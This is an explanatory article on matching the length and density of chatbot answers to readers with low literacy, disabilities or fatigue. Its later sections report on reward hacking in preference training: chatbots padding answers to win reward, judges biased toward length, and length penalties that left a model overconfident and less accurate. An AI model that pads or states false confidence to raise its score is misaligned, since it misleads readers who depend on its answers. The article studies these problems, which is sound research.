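# Matching the length and density of AI answers to what a reader can take in

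## What makes an answer too much for a reader?

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. It can write at almost any length and level of difficulty, but it tends to answer everyone in roughly the same way unless the user asks for something else. A person's cognitive capacity, or how much they can take in and use at a given moment, varies with the task, what they already know, their health and how tired they are. Fitting answers to that capacity matters most for people with cognitive disabilities, people who are exhausted and people who read with difficulty. This is a problem of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want and need, because a true and complete answer can still be useless to the person who asked for it.

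Suppose someone has just made soup and asks a chatbot whether it can go into the fridge while it is still hot. One chatbot might reply:

> Great question! Many people wonder about this, and it is worth getting right. Soup is a staple in lots of homes, and a good batch can last for days. When it comes to cooling it, there are a few things to keep in mind. Some people like to let soup cool on the counter first, while others prefer to put it away at once. Both habits are common. In general, you can put hot soup in the fridge. It helps to use small, shallow tubs, since soup cools more quickly that way. It is also a good idea to do this within two hours, as germs can grow in warm food. Let me know if you would like some soup recipes!

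Another might reply:

> Fine if split. Depth, not heat, is the risk: full pots stay warm at the core, where germs thrive. Two hours out, tops.

And another:

> Yes, you can put hot soup in the fridge. Pour it into small, shallow tubs first, so that it cools quickly. Put the tubs in the fridge within two hours. Germs can grow in soup that stays warm for longer.

The answers all give the same advice. The padded answer runs to 121 words, and the advice starts at the 69th. Its sentences are easy to understand, but its length is a problem because there are too many words. The 23-word answer is too dense, which means the reader has to do too much work per word, here by working out "split into what?" and "out of where?" The last answer includes those missing details in 40 words. It is an example of plain language, which is writing that its intended readers can find, understand and use.

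Formatting is separate from length and density. Putting the plain answer in bullet points with the time limit in bold would change neither its length nor its density, though a reader might find the time limit sooner. Formatting the padded answer the same way would produce ten bullet points, most of them still irrelevant. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) make the same distinctions in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, which analyzes real conversations with chatbots: length is the quantity of material, density is how much content the text compresses, and formatting is how the material looks on the screen.

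### Working memory and cognitive load

Reading depends on working memory, where a reader can hold and combine only a few ideas at a time, and only briefly. Cognitive load is the demand that a text or task places on working memory. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, explains where that demand comes from.

The main factor is how many ideas a person must hold together at once, which Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) call element interactivity in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*. Someone memorising chemical symbols can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about Cl for chlorine. Even a long, tedious list of symbols keeps the load low, because each can be learned separately. But the working for 3x = 9 has three lines (3x = 9, then 3x/3 = 9/3, then x = 3), which contain 15 symbols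 by the paper's count, and a beginner has to relate all of them to one another to understand any.

Word count is a poor guide to how much effort an answer takes to read. A list of twenty pharmacies and their addresses takes less effort than a single sentence telling a pensioner that she keeps a benefit unless her savings pass a limit, in which case the rate falls, unless she also cares for a relative.

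Intrinsic load comes from the material itself. For a given reader, a writer can lower it only by changing the material or by teaching the reader something first. Extraneous load comes from how the writer presents the material, and a better presentation removes it. In the soup example the intrinsic load is small, because the reader has to take in only two instructions, to use shallow tubs and to do it within two hours. The padded answer's opening and the dense answer's missing nouns both add extraneous load. Older versions of the theory also included germane load, the effort of learning itself. *The role of working memory for learning with context-personalized tasks* describes how later theorists counted that effort as part of intrinsic load or renamed it a resource, but the dispute matters little for judging a chatbot's answer.

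Separating related material is a well-studied source of extraneous load. *Evidence-based teaching* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which learners did better when related material, such as a picture and its text, appeared side by side. The gain was 0.63 of a standard deviation, a respectable effect in education research. That evidence comes from teaching materials, but a chatbot can also separate related material, for example by putting a warning four paragraphs below the step it applies to.

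Load also depends on the reader, because knowledge in long-term memory lets a person treat many elements as one. Chen and colleagues give the example of the word "dog", which someone just starting to read English sees as three separate letters and a practised reader sees as one thing. The same text can therefore overwhelm a novice but take an expert little effort. Explanations that help novices can also hinder experts, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

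There is fairly good evidence that how much support helps depends on what the reader already knows. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants in 2025. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that students who knew little learned more with strong support (an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations), while students who knew a lot learned more with weak support (about 0.43 in the other direction). *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* reports a similar pattern in reading experiments, where readers new to a subject understood a more elaborated text more deeply and readers who already knew the subject did better with a leaner one.

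All of this evidence comes from people who were trying to learn, which is somewhat different from wanting an answer to an everyday question. The pooled effect was also weaker in language and the humanities. Still, the evidence counts strongly against one right length for an answer. It also doesn't imply that people are permanently novices or experts, since a heart surgeon with a question about tax is a novice.

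### Who the readers are

Adults with low literacy are a very large group. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tests the reading of people aged 16 to 65, most recently in 2023. On average 26% scored at or below Level 1, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*: 17% at Level 1 and 9% below it. The share ran from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. (A figure of 31% also circulates. It comes from the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* and counts people who scored low in literacy or in numeracy, so it is not a measure of reading alone.)

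People at Level 1 can manage a single page of up to a few hundred words if it contains little or no distracting information and the question points fairly directly to the answer. People below Level 1 work with one sentence, or two simple sentences side by side. By that standard, the padded soup answer is short enough for a Level 1 reader, but more than half of it is distraction. Texts full of conditions are harder. The OECD lists conditional information as a frequent feature of tasks at Level 4, and only about 12% of adults score at Level 4 or above. Answers about medicines, benefits and contracts tend to contain many conditions.

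A low score rarely means that a person cannot read at all. The OECD's 2026 report *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* examined how adults with low skills judged whether single sentences made sense. Most of them judged most sentences correctly. Someone in the middle of Level 1 was right about nine times in ten, but people at that level took around six seconds per sentence, compared with four for the strongest readers. The report then sorted adults with low skills by speed and accuracy into four profiles of roughly equal size. Fluent readers were fast and accurate, effortful readers were accurate but slow, surface readers were fast but often wrong, and struggling readers were slow and often wrong.

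Readers with these profiles may have different problems with a chatbot's answers. An effortful reader could understand each sentence of a long answer but tire before the end. A surface reader might finish quickly but misunderstand it. For many struggling readers, the obstacle may be the language itself, since 38% of them were born abroad.

People with intellectual disabilities often have trouble with vocabulary, grammar and recognising written words. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 60% to 90% have difficulty understanding and producing language and that up to 95% have reduced literacy, but notes that no definitive figure exists. Public services often offer these readers Easy Read, a format with short sentences, common words and pictures.

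Readers with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may have no trouble with the words or grammar of a text but struggle to stay focused on it. All readers' minds wander to some extent, for 20% to 40% of reading time according to research cited in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*. *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty* (Kahmann, Ozuer and colleagues, 2021) links this wandering to how hard the text is. Mind wandering is modestly associated with poorer comprehension. *The relationship between mind wandering and reading comprehension* (Bonifacci, Viroli and colleagues, 2022) pooled 73 correlations and found an overall correlation of −0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one.

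Readers with ADHD-type symptoms may lose focus sooner than other readers. In *Mind wandering during attention performance*, the minds of people with many symptoms of inattention wandered more than others' during the first half of a reading task, about 16 minutes. In the second half, the others' minds wandered just as much. The participants weren't using chatbots, but if the pattern carries over, moving the advice to the front of an answer would help these readers more than trimming the end.

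Dyslexia makes recognising written words slow and error-prone, often in people who understand speech well, so every additional word takes effort to read, and hearing the answer read aloud may remove much of the difficulty. Aphasia is a loss of language that most often follows a stroke. A person with aphasia may reason as well as before but struggle to follow a sentence with one clause inside another, or get stuck on an uncommon word. Other brain injuries can leave language largely intact but damage attention, memory or stamina. In dementia, memory is usually the obstacle. Someone may read each sentence correctly but forget the first by the time they reach the fourth, and offering more detail at the end doesn't help a person who no longer remembers what the detail would be about.

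Fatigue can affect any reader. In interviews for *Defining fatigue from the experiences of patients living with chronic fatigue*, one of 16 participants described taking in all the words on a page and then being unable to "connect the bottom of the page to the top". This resembles a failure of working memory.

Experiments give this account limited support. *Language performance under sustained work and sleep deprivation conditions* (2007) tested the language skills of 38 students, all non-native English speakers, four times during a 28-hour sleep deprivation study. Their reading comprehension got worse, but their ability to identify antonyms did not. *Acute Sleep Restriction Has Differential Effects on Components of Attention* found that a single night with three hours in bed impaired vigilance and working memory but not switching between tasks. However, *Executive functioning is preserved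 in healthy young adults under acute sleep restriction* reports a contrary result, as its title states (executive functioning is the mental control people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold things in mind).

Losing a night's sleep is also different from living with an exhausting illness. At most, these studies suggest that tiredness can weaken a person's ability to connect ideas while leaving their knowledge of words intact. Such a reader could understand every word in the dense soup answer and still be unable to work out what to do with the pot.

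These needs conflict. A dyslexic cook might prefer the 23-word answer because there is less to decode and she can fill in the gaps herself, while a person with an intellectual disability would need the 40-word one. Repeating the main point may help someone with dementia but lose someone with ADHD. Definitions that a newcomer depends on will slow down a nurse with a migraine. These are inferences from what each condition makes hard, not results from trials that compared the groups, but they are hard to avoid. Many people also belong to several groups at once, and a diagnosis is a poor guide to how much someone can take in at a given hour. A retired accountant recovering from a brain injury may want the full answer about his pension in the morning but only two sentences of it at night.

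### What a readability score misses

An obvious remedy is to measure how hard a text is and hold every answer below some limit. Formulas for this have existed for about a century. One of the best known, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948, uses only the length of sentences and the length of words:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text, and Flesch's scale labels anything from 90 upwards very easy. Here are the two shorter soup answers, with "hours" counted as one syllable:

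| | Dense answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 23 | 40 |
| Sentences | 3 | 4 |
| Syllables | 23 | 45 |
| Words per sentence | 7.67 | 10 |
| Syllables per word | 1.000 | 1.125 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 114.5 | 101.5 |

The dense answer scores 13 points easier because the formula is based only on syllables and sentence length, and the answer has short sentences made up of one-syllable words. The missing nouns do not affect the score, and shuffling the words within each sentence would not either.

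Readability formulas can also rate a text as harder than readers find it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) describes a summary of a medical study that human judges found fairly easy, at 4.05 out of 5, while most formulas placed it at college level or above. The summary used the phrase "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this is a very serious lung disease. The formulas count the long term against the text and don't take the explanation into account. Across 60 summaries of scientific papers, Flesch Reading Ease had a correlation of 0.29 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the related Flesch-Kincaid grade level had a correlation of 0.16. Language models did better as judges, with the best at 0.56.

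Eye movements show reading effort more directly than ratings, which are opinions about ease. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults as they read news articles. Each paragraph appeared at random in its original form or in a version that language teachers had simplified. The simpler versions saved native speakers 12 milliseconds per word and second-language readers 32. The researchers then tested which scoring methods could predict where reading would get easier. Classic readability formulas, commercial systems used in education, and leading language models all did poorly. Simple properties of the words did better, above all surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it.

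That fits the dense soup answer, whose words are short and familiar but appear where a reader does not expect them. It also weakens the case for using language models as judges, since a model can agree with people's opinions of a text and still predict their eye movements poorly. Neither team set out to test readers with cognitive disabilities. A very low score is still a useful warning that sentences or words are too long, but a high score is weak evidence that any particular person will understand the text.

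### Why this is an alignment problem

Much of the way a chatbot answers comes from preference training. The developer has the model write two answers to the same question, and a rater, either a person or a model standing in for one, picks the better answer. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model to score answers, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. In the standard version, the reward model learns scores r such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

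Suppose that 70 out of 100 raters prefer a full answer to a question and 30 prefer a plain one. The scores that best fit those choices put the full answer ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Training towards the higher score then pushes the chatbot to give everyone the full answer, unless the conversation contains some sign of which kind the reader prefers. Readers who prefer the plain answer may hardly ever get it, even though 30% of raters chose it. Length bias, a tendency to score answers by their length instead of their quality, can increase the full answer's lead. If few of the raters have aphasia, dementia or an exhausting illness, the preferences of people with these conditions will barely affect the scores.

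A rater only has to compare two answers, but the person who asked has to act on one, perhaps in pain or at the end of a night shift, and may need a condition that doesn't appear until the fifth paragraph. A model can therefore satisfy the average rater and still fail the reader. Making the model more capable doesn't fix this by itself, because training on the same ratings pooled across many people makes it better at pleasing the same average rater. Developers can also easily miss the failure, since someone who gives up halfway through an answer may close the window without rating it.

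## Why did training on human preferences produce long answers?

Preference training tends to make answers longer because of how it turns people's choices into a score. Developers did not intend this. When OpenAI had people evaluate InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, its instructions counted "overly long or rambling answers" as unhelpful, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

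### How a weak tendency becomes a strong one

When raters compare two answers, they choose the longer one somewhat more often. This preference is partly justified, since a longer answer has more room for the facts a reader needs. But raters also find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, as Wang, Tian and colleagues note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

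The reward model learns from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier, which depends only on the difference between two scores. When the developer then trains the chatbot towards higher scores, another term in the calculation keeps its writing fairly close to how it was before.

Suppose the longer answer wins 600 out of 1,000 comparisons and is 100 words longer on average. A reward model that learns only this pattern will score the longer answer higher by ln(600/400), which is about 0.41, or 0.004 per word. The padded soup answer is 81 words longer than the plain one, so it scores about 0.33 higher. The formula predicts that 58% of raters would prefer it, even though the extra words add no advice.

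Suppose that raters choose an answer without a factual error over the same answer with the error 65% of the time. Fixing the error then raises the reward by ln(65/35), or about 0.62, and adding 150 words raises it nearly as much. Adding words is also easier, since a chatbot can't always find its own mistakes. Raters chose the longer answer only 60% of the time, but the reward model gives added length a higher score every time.

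Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that the same shortcut appears with this method when training goes far enough.

### Tracing the effect to length

Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that answers grew longer during preference training, but they mostly attributed this to a quirk of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They trained small open models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions, where the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons; votes on answers to technical questions, where it won 59.6%; and machine-made preferences between replies in a conversation, where it won 63.1%. The preference for longer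 answers in the data was therefore fairly slight.

On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To separate the effect of length from that of other changes, the team sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rise within groups was only 2% of the total gain for the general questions, compared with 27% for the conversations and 53% for the technical questions. The technical figure was probably highest because those answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

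The team then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On general questions, this model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while a model from normal preference training beat it in 58%. The judges were AI models imitating human raters, so they may also have favored longer answers.

Padding alone doesn't explain that result. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the answers were even longer (141 tokens on average, against 118) but won only 48% of the time. They suspect that the limit on drifting from the original style led the model to add description instead of repeating itself.

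The reward model's scores favored longer answers much more strongly than its training data did. On general questions, its scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. The team tracked its predictions during training and found that they stayed near 50% for most pairs. The confident predictions were mostly for pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one, and when a confident prediction was wrong, the model had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

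Balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often gave mixed results. On technical questions, the trained model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the judges preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. On general questions, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance at predicting raters' choices. Developers can also subtract a length penalty from the reward, but this also has side effects.

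### Judges with the same bias

Length bias also affected the benchmarks that developers use to compare chatbots. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval, a chatbot responds to 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's score is its win rate.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change a model's AlpacaEval score. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they asked it to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information.

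Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. It fits this formula to the judge's choices:

P(chatbot wins) = logistic(quality + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of length differences) + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The quality term reflects how the chatbot compares with the baseline, the instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder than others, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word counts for less as the difference in length grows. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, if the length term is 0.6 and the other terms are zero, the chatbot wins 65% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

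With the correction, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's ranking of chatbots also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of answers. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant. Open models that had gone through preference training fell the furthest in the ranking, which suggests they had benefited from the judge's bias.

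The corrected score is fairer to concise chatbots, but it can't be used to find the right length for a reader, because it is calculated as if both answers in each pair were equally long. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't show which length is right either, since voters there may also prefer longer answers.

### How much do chatbots overshoot?

A benchmark called YapBench, which Borisov, Gröger and colleagues introduced in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), measures excess length directly. It has 304 English prompts that need very little in reply: 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 messages with too little information to act on, such as "42" or a row of dots. For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest reply that would still be correct, clear and sufficient. They then counted the characters that a chatbot wrote beyond that:

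excess length = max(0, length of the reply − length of the shortest sufficient reply)

A model's overall score is the average of its median excess lengths for the three kinds of prompt. Among 76 models, scores ranged from 23 characters (about four words) for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 characters (well over 200 words) for GLM-4.5.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was also one of the oldest models in the test. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it replied "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added facts about the planet's size. Newer models were only slightly wordier overall, with a correlation of 0.21 between release date and excess length. Excess length also depended on the kind of prompt. GPT-5's answers were typically 8.5 characters too long on factual questions but 272.5 too long on unclear messages. Gemini 3 Flash answered the unclear message "42" with facts about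 molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026. YapBench also didn't test any readers, and it can't detect answers that are too short or too dense. The dense soup answer, for example, would have an excess of zero when measured against the plain one. Preference training is a likely cause of the extra words, but the benchmark doesn't test for causes.

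### Newer reward models can err the other way

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model produced a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordy rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). The study then measured how often each reward model scored each correct version above the wrong answer. Without length bias, the rate would be the same for both versions.

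| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | Concise, after correction | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, from 2023, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, so its 83.7% came from favouring longer answers rather than recognising correct ones. The four newer models all did worse when the correct answer was wordy, by 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the bias towards length. Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect, so that a concise wrong answer sometimes scores higher than a wordy correct one.

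On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, the newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between score and length from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of that may be justified, because better answers are often longer. They penalized longer answers in a narrower situation, where a language model had stretched a finished answer to nearly three times its length.

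The correction works inside the reward model, which represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, before scoring it. The team averaged these lists for the wordy correct answers and subtracted the average for the concise ones. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction p that represents wordiness. They then removed the part of each answer's list that lay along that direction:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

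If h were just (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected list would be (0, 4). The reward model computes its score from the corrected list and needs no retraining.

The correction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers for all five models, though Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement on wordy answers was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to around chance on both wordy and concise answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 hardly changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The team also used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 candidate answers but didn't train a chatbot with them, so the effect on a trained chatbot's answers is unknown.

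A penalty for wordiness could help someone who tires quickly but harm a beginner who needs every step explained. Removing length bias keeps the reward model from favoring long or short answers because of their length, but the model still has no information about who is reading.

### Whose preferences did developers collect?

Published information about raters is sparse and mostly several years old. Nineteen of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT replied to a survey. Of those, 89% reported a university degree, none had less than a high school education, and none was 65 or older. The published results don't mention disability. OpenAI selected its raters partly for how closely their rankings matched its researchers' rankings.

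Such screening is common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes developers keeping only raters who agree closely with experts, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that developers expect raters to be well educated and have excellent English. This helps exclude careless raters, but it could also exclude someone who consistently picks the plainer answer because the other one is too hard to read.

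Anthropic asked workers about disability in a survey for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Of the 115 who replied, one reported a cognitive difficulty and 106 reported no disability. About two-thirds had a degree, compared with one-third of the US population. These workers were choosing the more harmful of two answers, not the more helpful one, so the survey is only indirect evidence about who shaped the length of answers.

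OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. This seems feasible, since only 45.7% of participants in *STAR* (2024), a Google DeepMind study of harmful outputs, reported having no disability. It may also be necessary. *DisaBench* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 100 disabled people, found that people needed disability-specific knowledge to recognise certain harms, such as answers getting worse after a user mentions a disability.

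Developers also collect ratings from the public. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that ChatGPT users in 193 countries can give feedback, which makes the raters far more varied than a few dozen contractors.

Part of the reason may be that most people want long answers. Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers won more often in all three datasets they studied, and they accept that length can reflect useful information. Borisov and colleagues accept that teaching, step-by-step instructions and careful drafting need more words, and plan to add such tasks so that their benchmark doesn't reward extreme brevity. Ratings may overstate the benefit of length, since a long explanation can make people more confident in an answer without making it more accurate. But a chatbot that was brief with everyone would also fail many of its users.

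Even if most people want detail, pooled ratings can hide a minority's preference, however strong it is. Suppose 95 out of 100 raters choose a detailed answer over a short one 70% of the time, while the other five, who struggle with long texts, choose it only 10% of the time. The detailed answer wins 67% of all comparisons, compared with 70% without those five raters. If a quarter of the raters struggled with long texts, the detailed answer would still win 55% of the time and get the higher score.

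Recruiting more disabled raters would therefore do little to improve the length of answers if developers still pool everyone's choices into a single score. These raters' choices would help more if the reward model also had information about each rater's needs, and if the chatbot could find out the needs of the person asking.

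## What happens when a model is trained to be brief?

The obvious way to get shorter answers is to make length cost something during training. A length penalty does this by subtracting an amount from the reward for each token written. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this version:

penalized reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

λ (lambda) sets the penalty for length. At λ = 4, cutting 100 tokens from an answer raises its reward by 4 points if the reward model's score stays the same. That is a large gain, because raters would choose an answer with a 4-point lead 98% of the time if the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier. Training therefore favors the shorter answer even when the cut makes it worse, as long as the score falls by less than 4 points.

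At four tokens for every three words, cutting the padded soup answer to the plain one saves about 108 tokens and earns 4.3 points for removing words that nobody needed. Cutting the plain answer to the dense one saves about 23 more tokens and earns another 0.9 points, although it removes the words that made the advice clear. The formula gives both cuts the same number of points per token. The second cut is discouraged only if it lowers the reward model's score, and the score may not fall by enough to offset the 0.9 points.

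### Multiplying instead of subtracting

A subtracted penalty also lets a chatbot earn reward for brevity without answering well. If two answers are equally wrong, the shorter one scores higher. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, propose a method called GR3 that closes this loophole. It builds on a common kind of training in which the chatbot writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the answers that score above the group's average become more likely. GR3 rescales each reward before making that comparison:

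rescaled reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

The number α (alpha), which sets the strength of the effect, was 0.33 in the mathematics experiments. There, a correct answer starts with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with 0. A correct answer of average length gets 0.75, one of half that length gets 0.86, and one of twice the length gets 0.60. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so shortening it doesn't raise its reward. Comparing each answer with its own group also allows longer answers to hard questions, because all the answers to a hard question tend to be long.

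Li and colleagues set α to the largest value at which an answer with the top reward and average length almost always stayed at or above the group's average reward. For chat this was 0.00133, so doubling an answer's length lowered its reward by about 0.1%. Such a small difference can still matter, because the training divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which magnifies the gaps between nearly tied answers.

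These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks that use an AI judge:

| | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of the answers, while GR3 kept it almost the same and scored slightly higher. The Arena-Hard scores lack the length correction described earlier, which the AlpacaEval scores include, so any bias the Arena-Hard judge has toward longer answers would have helped ordinary training. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the two methods nearly tied on Arena-Hard (85.8 and 85.9), and GR3's answers grew from 1,139 tokens to 1,377.

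Other penalties did worse. Subtracting a penalty quickly shortened the answers and lowered their quality at every strength the team tried. An earlier method by Arora and Zanette compared each answer's length with the spread of lengths in its group. On easy questions the lengths hardly vary, so even a few extra tokens count as extreme. One model trained this way got 60.5% of a standard set of mathematics problems right, compared with 87.2% after ordinary training. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

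GR3 is good evidence that a chatbot can improve without padding its answers, but weaker evidence that the answers suit their readers. If a model fits more useful content into the same 1,178 tokens, its sentences may have become denser, and the results cover only scores and lengths, not density. An answer that long is also nearly 900 words, far too many for someone who can take in only two sentences.

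### A shorter answer can be more confident and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for side effects of the subtracted penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on general prompts with the same reward model that Li and colleagues used for chat. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated the training four times at each setting. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on 1,000 open trivia questions, where the model wrote its own answer and stated how likely that answer was to be right.

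| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. With the strongest penalty, the model got 59% of the open questions wrong while stating an average confidence of 84%. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the chance that the right one had the higher confidence fell from 72% to 65%.

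The models trained with no penalty did about as well as the original, so the penalty caused the damage, not the rest of the training. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have seen shorter answers and missed the damage. The team also tested whether the model gave up correct answers when a user pushed back, and found no significant change.

Only the results at λ = 8 are clearly significant, and even there the estimate for open questions is rough, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. Still, the failure it describes would be especially bad for readers with little capacity to spare, because a person too tired to check an answer has to rely on how sure it sounds.

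### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

The explanation starts with how a developer removes a single feature, such as length, from a reward:

corrected score = original score − g × length

Here g measures how strongly the score depends on length. The developer estimates it from a fixed set of answers, controlling for the other features they track. Suppose the original score is 2 × length + 1 × confidence, plus everything else the reward model responds to. The estimate of g is 2, and subtracting 2 × length leaves a corrected score of 1 × confidence plus the rest. On that fixed set, length no longer affects the score, and the weight on confidence is unchanged.

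The chatbot then trains on the corrected score and writes new answers, in which length and confidence tend to change together. For a simplified case, with features that follow a normal distribution, the paper's calculation gives the size of the shift:

change in confidence = −g × (covariance of length and confidence) / β

The number β (beta) sets how strongly the chatbot is kept close to its original writing. The covariance is positive if longer answers tend to be more confident and negative if they tend to be less confident. Hedging adds words, so "Probably Lima, but I'm not certain" is longer than "Lima". If more confident answers are usually shorter, the covariance is negative, the two minus signs cancel, and removing the reward for length raises confidence. The same formula applies to quality, so where longer answers tend to be better, removing that reward makes answers worse.

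The experiment used a fixed λ instead of an estimated g, but the same reasoning applies. Reward models often score a confident statement above a hedged one, so dropping a hedge can both raise the score and avoid the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues think this happened, though they didn't directly test whether the reward for confidence had more influence after the penalty.

They call the general problem reward bias substitution. Their classification of what a fix can do depends on whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether some other unwanted feature changed too:

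| True quality | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful fix | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The Llama experiment was a harmful substitution. A contaminated success, in which a model improves overall but gains a new bias, is the easiest result to mistake for a real success because the improvement hides the bias.

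Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell these outcomes apart, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four starting models that have identical scores on the fixed set. The same fix then leads to a success in one model, a contaminated success in another, a harmful substitution in a third and an overcorrection in the fourth. It helps to compare the answers that the chatbot writes with and without the fix, measuring both their quality and their other features.

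A published correction by Huang and colleagues cut the average correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 on one benchmark. But a chatbot in training has to choose among answers to the same question, and there the average strength of the link rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. When one of them was used to pick the best of 64 answers to each school mathematics problem, its pick was correct 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5% before the correction.

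The team also reviewed 30 published fixes for biases in preference training and found that none reports enough to show that it worked:

- For five, there is evidence that quality fell in at least one setting. These include the balanced data that Singhal and colleagues tried and the correction by Fein and colleagues, who share two authors with this review. In the new tests, that correction helped with four reward models out of five.
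- Twelve report better quality but leave out changes in other features that would rule out a substitution.
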